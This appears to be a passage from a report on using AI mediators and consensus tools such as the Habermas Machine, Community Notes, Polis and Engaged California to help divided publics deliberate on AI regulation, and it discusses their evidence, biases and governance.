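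*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) had groups divide money between charities. Many groups already agreed, which probably left AI facilitators little room to help. The study also had no human facilitators for comparison. None of these experiments repeats the British one, so the evidence that an AI mediator reduces division on political questions still comes mainly from the team that built it.

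*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines which voting rule an AI mediator should use. Suppose that in the example about testing AI models, the person who ranked B first had ranked A first instead. Three people would then rank A first, so A would win even though the other two rank it last. Under the "proportional veto" principle that the paper favors, any bloc can rule out a share of the options that depends on its size. Here the two opponents can block A and the three supporters can block C, which leaves B. This rule may be better for laws that must survive a change of government, because it avoids the outcome that a large minority would most want to repeal.

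Participants' time is also a constraint, because they still have to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) would let AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Participation would then take almost no effort, but it would no longer include the discussion through which people change their minds. A legislator could learn what the AI representatives had agreed to and still face voters who had never considered the compromise.

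### How Community Notes finds agreement

Bridging means ranking content by whether people who usually disagree both approve of it. The largest working example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough, and the score does not depend simply on how many people liked it. The algorithm models each rating like this:

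predicted rating = overall mean + user leniency + note quality + (user viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Leniency is a user's general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The algorithm calculates a viewpoint for each user and each note by finding the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. It isn't told who is on the left or the right, but among American users the viewpoint scale roughly follows the political one. Quality is the approval that leniency and viewpoint cannot explain.

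Suppose a rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Suppose also that the overall mean rating is 0.5, no user is unusually lenient, and users on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and users on the right +1.

| Note | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Note viewpoint | Note quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one side | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Half accepted by the other side | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
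| Liked by both sides | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

X's published threshold for showing a note is a quality score of about 0.4, so only the note that both sides like would appear. If 90 people on the left and 10 on the right had rated the note that only one side likes, its average rating would be 0.9, but its quality score would still be 0. In practice, X also pulls scores toward zero when a note has few ratings, so even a note that both sides like needs enough ratings before it appears.

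Because of this caution, most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, studied 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than 10% of them. The published share of English-language notes fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025. Meta began testing a similar system in the United States in April 2025 and said in September that it had published about 6% of 15,000 notes. Some unpublished notes are bad or unnecessary, but accurate notes on the most divisive subjects are also likely to go unpublished because one side dislikes their content.

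Notes are slow too. The institute found that the average time from writing a note to publishing it fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to about two weeks in 2025, but most people who will ever see a post have seen it by then. Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that reposts fell by almost half once a note appeared, but that late notes had much less effect. Since July 2025, X has let AI programs write notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. This could make more notes available sooner, but it doesn't shorten the wait for raters on both sides to approve them.

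A system that requires agreement from both sides can still flag one side more often. Renault and colleagues found in 2025 that X's Community Notes had flagged more than twice as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats as misleading. Users on the right also had to approve the notes, so the imbalance counts in the method's favor if Republicans posted more false claims. A similar imbalance would still be awkward for an AI safety forum that needed Republican politicians to trust it.

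### Mapping opinion with Polis

The open-source platform Polis (also known as Pol.is) finds agreement without writing any statements of its own. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others. They cannot reply to each other, which leaves no opportunity to argue. Software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which unite them.

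Polis can find statements that unite the groups by multiplying each group's level of agreement. Suppose a ban on some AI product has 90% support in a group of 750 people but only 20% in a group of 250, while a labeling rule has 70% support in each. The ban wins a simple vote because it has 72.5% support overall, compared with 70% for the labeling rule. But the labeling rule ranks higher when the levels are multiplied, scoring 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 against 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the ban.

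Taiwan's vTaiwan project made Polis famous. In 2015 it consulted the public about Uber, whose ordinary drivers were competing with licensed taxis. Participants first split into groups for and against the company. They could then submit new statements, and those that both groups supported rose to the top. About 95% agreed with a statement that the government should use the opportunity to make taxis match Uber's quality. In 2016 the government adopted rules that allowed app-based taxi services.

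The agreement did not end the dispute. Uber suspended its service for about two months in 2017 after heavy fines, and in 2019 the government stopped it from using rental cars as if they were taxis. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that vTaiwan had covered 26 issues and that about 80% had led to some government action. That is a good record for a voluntary process, although officials probably chose issues they were willing to act on.

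Polis has also worked in a conservative part of the United States. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it to suggest how their county should develop over the next 25 years. They cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas, and more than half of the ideas won at least 80% agreement. Google's Jigsaw group used AI to summarize the results. But people find it easier to agree on wishes for their hometown than on who should bear the burden of a law.

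### A public constitution for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask Americans how an AI system should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its answers. The experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, tested whether the public could write a constitution.

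About 1,000 people, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They split into two opinion groups but agreed on most statements. They disagreed, for example, on whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. The researchers kept statements that had enough support in both groups, merged duplicates and rewrote them as instructions for a model. The resulting 75 principles overlapped by about half with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

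Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and users found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including disability and physical appearance. The two models reflected similar political views.

This remains an unusually direct link from public input to a working AI system, but it was a research experiment and had little influence on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. The experiment also covered a chatbot's behavior, not the legal duties of the company that makes it. Participants could not ask for outside audits or fines, and the harder disagreements are about measures like these.

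### Agreement on a sentence and agreement on a law

A statement can win approval because it leaves out what people disagree about. Suppose 90% of a group agree that someone independent should test advanced AI models before release, but half of those people would accept only government testers and the other half only private ones. The statement has 90% support, but a bill that named either kind of tester would have the support of only 45% of the group. Similarly, in the Senate talks of September 2026, Cruz and Klobuchar agreed that a safety law was needed but got stuck on who would run the tests.

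Systems that select for approval may therefore favor vague wording. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, notes that vague statements can win high support despite low quality, while specific proposals can be high quality but win little support. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that statements were informative in groups of five but warns that larger groups could get short, bland ones.

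*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) shows how this can happen. The researchers gave several systems a set of conflicting opinions on whether we live in a golden age of democracy. An ordinary language model instructed to act like the Habermas Machine began with a vague acknowledgment that the subject was "complex and contentious". The Habermas Machine took a clearer position, that democracy is in danger worldwide, but its statement kept little of one contributor's opinion that democracy was more widespread than ever.

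Tessler and colleagues reasonably reply that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a continuing disagreement, and that such common ground can be a starting point for later proposals. A clear account of where people differ could help a legislature if it showed, for example, that most participants accept testing but disagree about who should do it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that developers could also instruct the system to highlight disagreement instead of consensus.

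Some philosophers doubt that consensus should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. In this view, Habermas did not think that discussion should aim at consensus, and a system that optimizes for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, describes most such platforms as "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". That seems fair to Polis, whose users cannot reply to one another, but less fair to the Habermas Machine, which asks people to respond to the group's position, though never directly to one another.

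### How a mediator can tilt the result

Bias can enter before anyone reads a draft. Participants rank only the few drafts that the system selects, and it selects them by predicting preferences that nobody has expressed. If the predictions are less accurate for some participants, those people in effect have a weaker vote. The follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine identifies people who write in nonstandard English or another language as the most likely to be disadvantaged.

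Tessler and colleagues measured how far the AI mediator's statements leaned toward one side of each question and found that the lean did not predict which way participants moved. This is reassuring about their version, but it doesn't rule out bias in other systems. Someone who wanted to steer a group could use a different model, train it on different people or omit a compromise from the drafts.

Large groups make errors harder to notice. The follow-up essay suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements in two further rounds. Participants could check the text at every stage. But if only 20 of the 1,000 people share a concern, at least 80 tables will have no one with that concern. It will reach the final text only if at least one of the other tables includes it in its statement and it is kept in both rounds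 of merging.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automated summaries can make people sound more united than they are. He proposes showing participants how the system categorized their contributions and letting them report mistakes. He would also reject any tool that preserves minority views less well than human summarizers do. A public body could require both safeguards before it buys a system.

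### Whether people trust a process that AI runs

People may be less willing to join a forum if they know that AI will run it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people chosen to be representative of the German population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in a public forum, three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. When AI did the task, people were about 0.15 standard deviations less interested in taking part and expected the quality of discussion to be about 0.22 standard deviations lower.

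These effects were modest, but people were particularly doubtful about AI summarizing contributions and combining opinions, which is most of what a mediator does. They were about as comfortable with AI as with humans for fact-checking. The penalty was largest among people who saw high risks or few benefits in AI, and small or absent among those who felt positively about it.

This is a particular problem for a forum about AI. Suppose half the public is worried about AI and half is not, and 10% of each half would join a forum with human moderators. If AI moderation cuts the worried half's rate to 8%, worried people make up only 44% of participants. An AI company could then report, truthfully, that participants were fairly relaxed about its products. American Democrats have become more negative about AI than Republicans, so the same effect might skew a forum by party, although no one seems to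 have tested this.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that their respondents only imagined the process, and that direct experience might make people more favorable. Some evidence supports this. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had written the statements, and participants still preferred them. Gelauff and colleagues found in 2023 that people rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one. But everyone in those studies had already agreed to take part, so the results don't show how people who would have stayed away would respond.

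People can also trust AI mediators too much. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarizes a response by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg to the British study. They suggest that participants may have seen the system as objective because they misunderstood the choices behind it, such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned it. If so, some of the 56% preference for its statements came from an unwarranted belief in its neutrality.

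### Who controls the mediator

Whoever runs an AI mediator decides which question people discuss, which opinions count as off-topic and which voting rule picks the winner. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites work by Palomo Hernández, who argues that these technical choices build in a view of what deliberation is for. Human moderators and the organizers of deliberative polls make similar choices, but a single AI system can apply the same choices to thousands of groups at once.

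Weinberg adds that a small number of private companies control most of the technology, public agencies often lack staff who can check it, and no international standard exists for such tools. These problems matter most when the subject is AI regulation, because the company supplying the mediator may be one the rules would restrict. Meta's control over the questions in its forums is a milder form of this conflict of interest.

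Openness can partly limit this power. X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and its ratings data, so outsiders can recalculate a note's score and study which notes fail. Tessler and colleagues have released their questions and data. But reading the code of a voting rule is much easier than finding out why a language model drafted one compromise instead of another. A forum on AI law would be safer if a university or public agency ran open-source models for it and advisers from opposing sides approved the questions.

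### What these tools have been tried on

No published study appears to have had Democrats and Republicans use an AI mediator to discuss an AI law, though there are cases that include some of these elements.

| Tool | AI rules | Americans divided by party |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | No published test | No, British participants only |
| Community Notes | No, it checks individual posts | In daily use, but it infers viewpoints from ratings instead of asking about party |
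| Polis | Yes, in Collective Constitutional AI, on how a chatbot should behave | Used with Americans, but without a published comparison of the parties |
| Stanford's automated moderator | Yes, in Meta's forums on chatbots | Yes, on climate and energy |
| AI sorting of public comments | Yes, in California | Americans took part, but the announced results do not compare parties |

Stanford's tool comes closest to a test on divided Americans. It moderates online video discussions, managing the speaking order and prompting quiet people to contribute, but it does not draft compromises. In 2021, 962 Americans used it to discuss climate and energy, and the organizers reported that the parties moved closer together on many proposals. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether such a moderator can reproduce the effects of meeting in person. The climate result is encouraging because the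 subject was already strongly partisan, but the conversation and briefing materials may have contributed more to it than the software did.

California has gone furthest on AI policy. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026) describes an online consultation, modeled on Taiwan's, that opened to all state residents in May. Participants first answered questions about AI, work and the economy and suggested government actions. A smaller group, meant to reflect the state's workforce, was then to discuss the ideas live. Staff use AI to query and sort the comments, according to Government Technology, but people conduct the discussion.

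Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 people took part. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and setting rules for safe use. Ordinary polls already show similar priorities. Participants volunteered, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably overrepresented. The themes are also too broad to show a legislator whether participants would accept a particular fine or testing requirement.

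An executive order directs state agencies to use the consultation's findings "to the extent practicable", according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. That wording leaves the decision to the agencies. Governor Gavin Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and his successor will be free to ignore the findings or run the next consultation differently.
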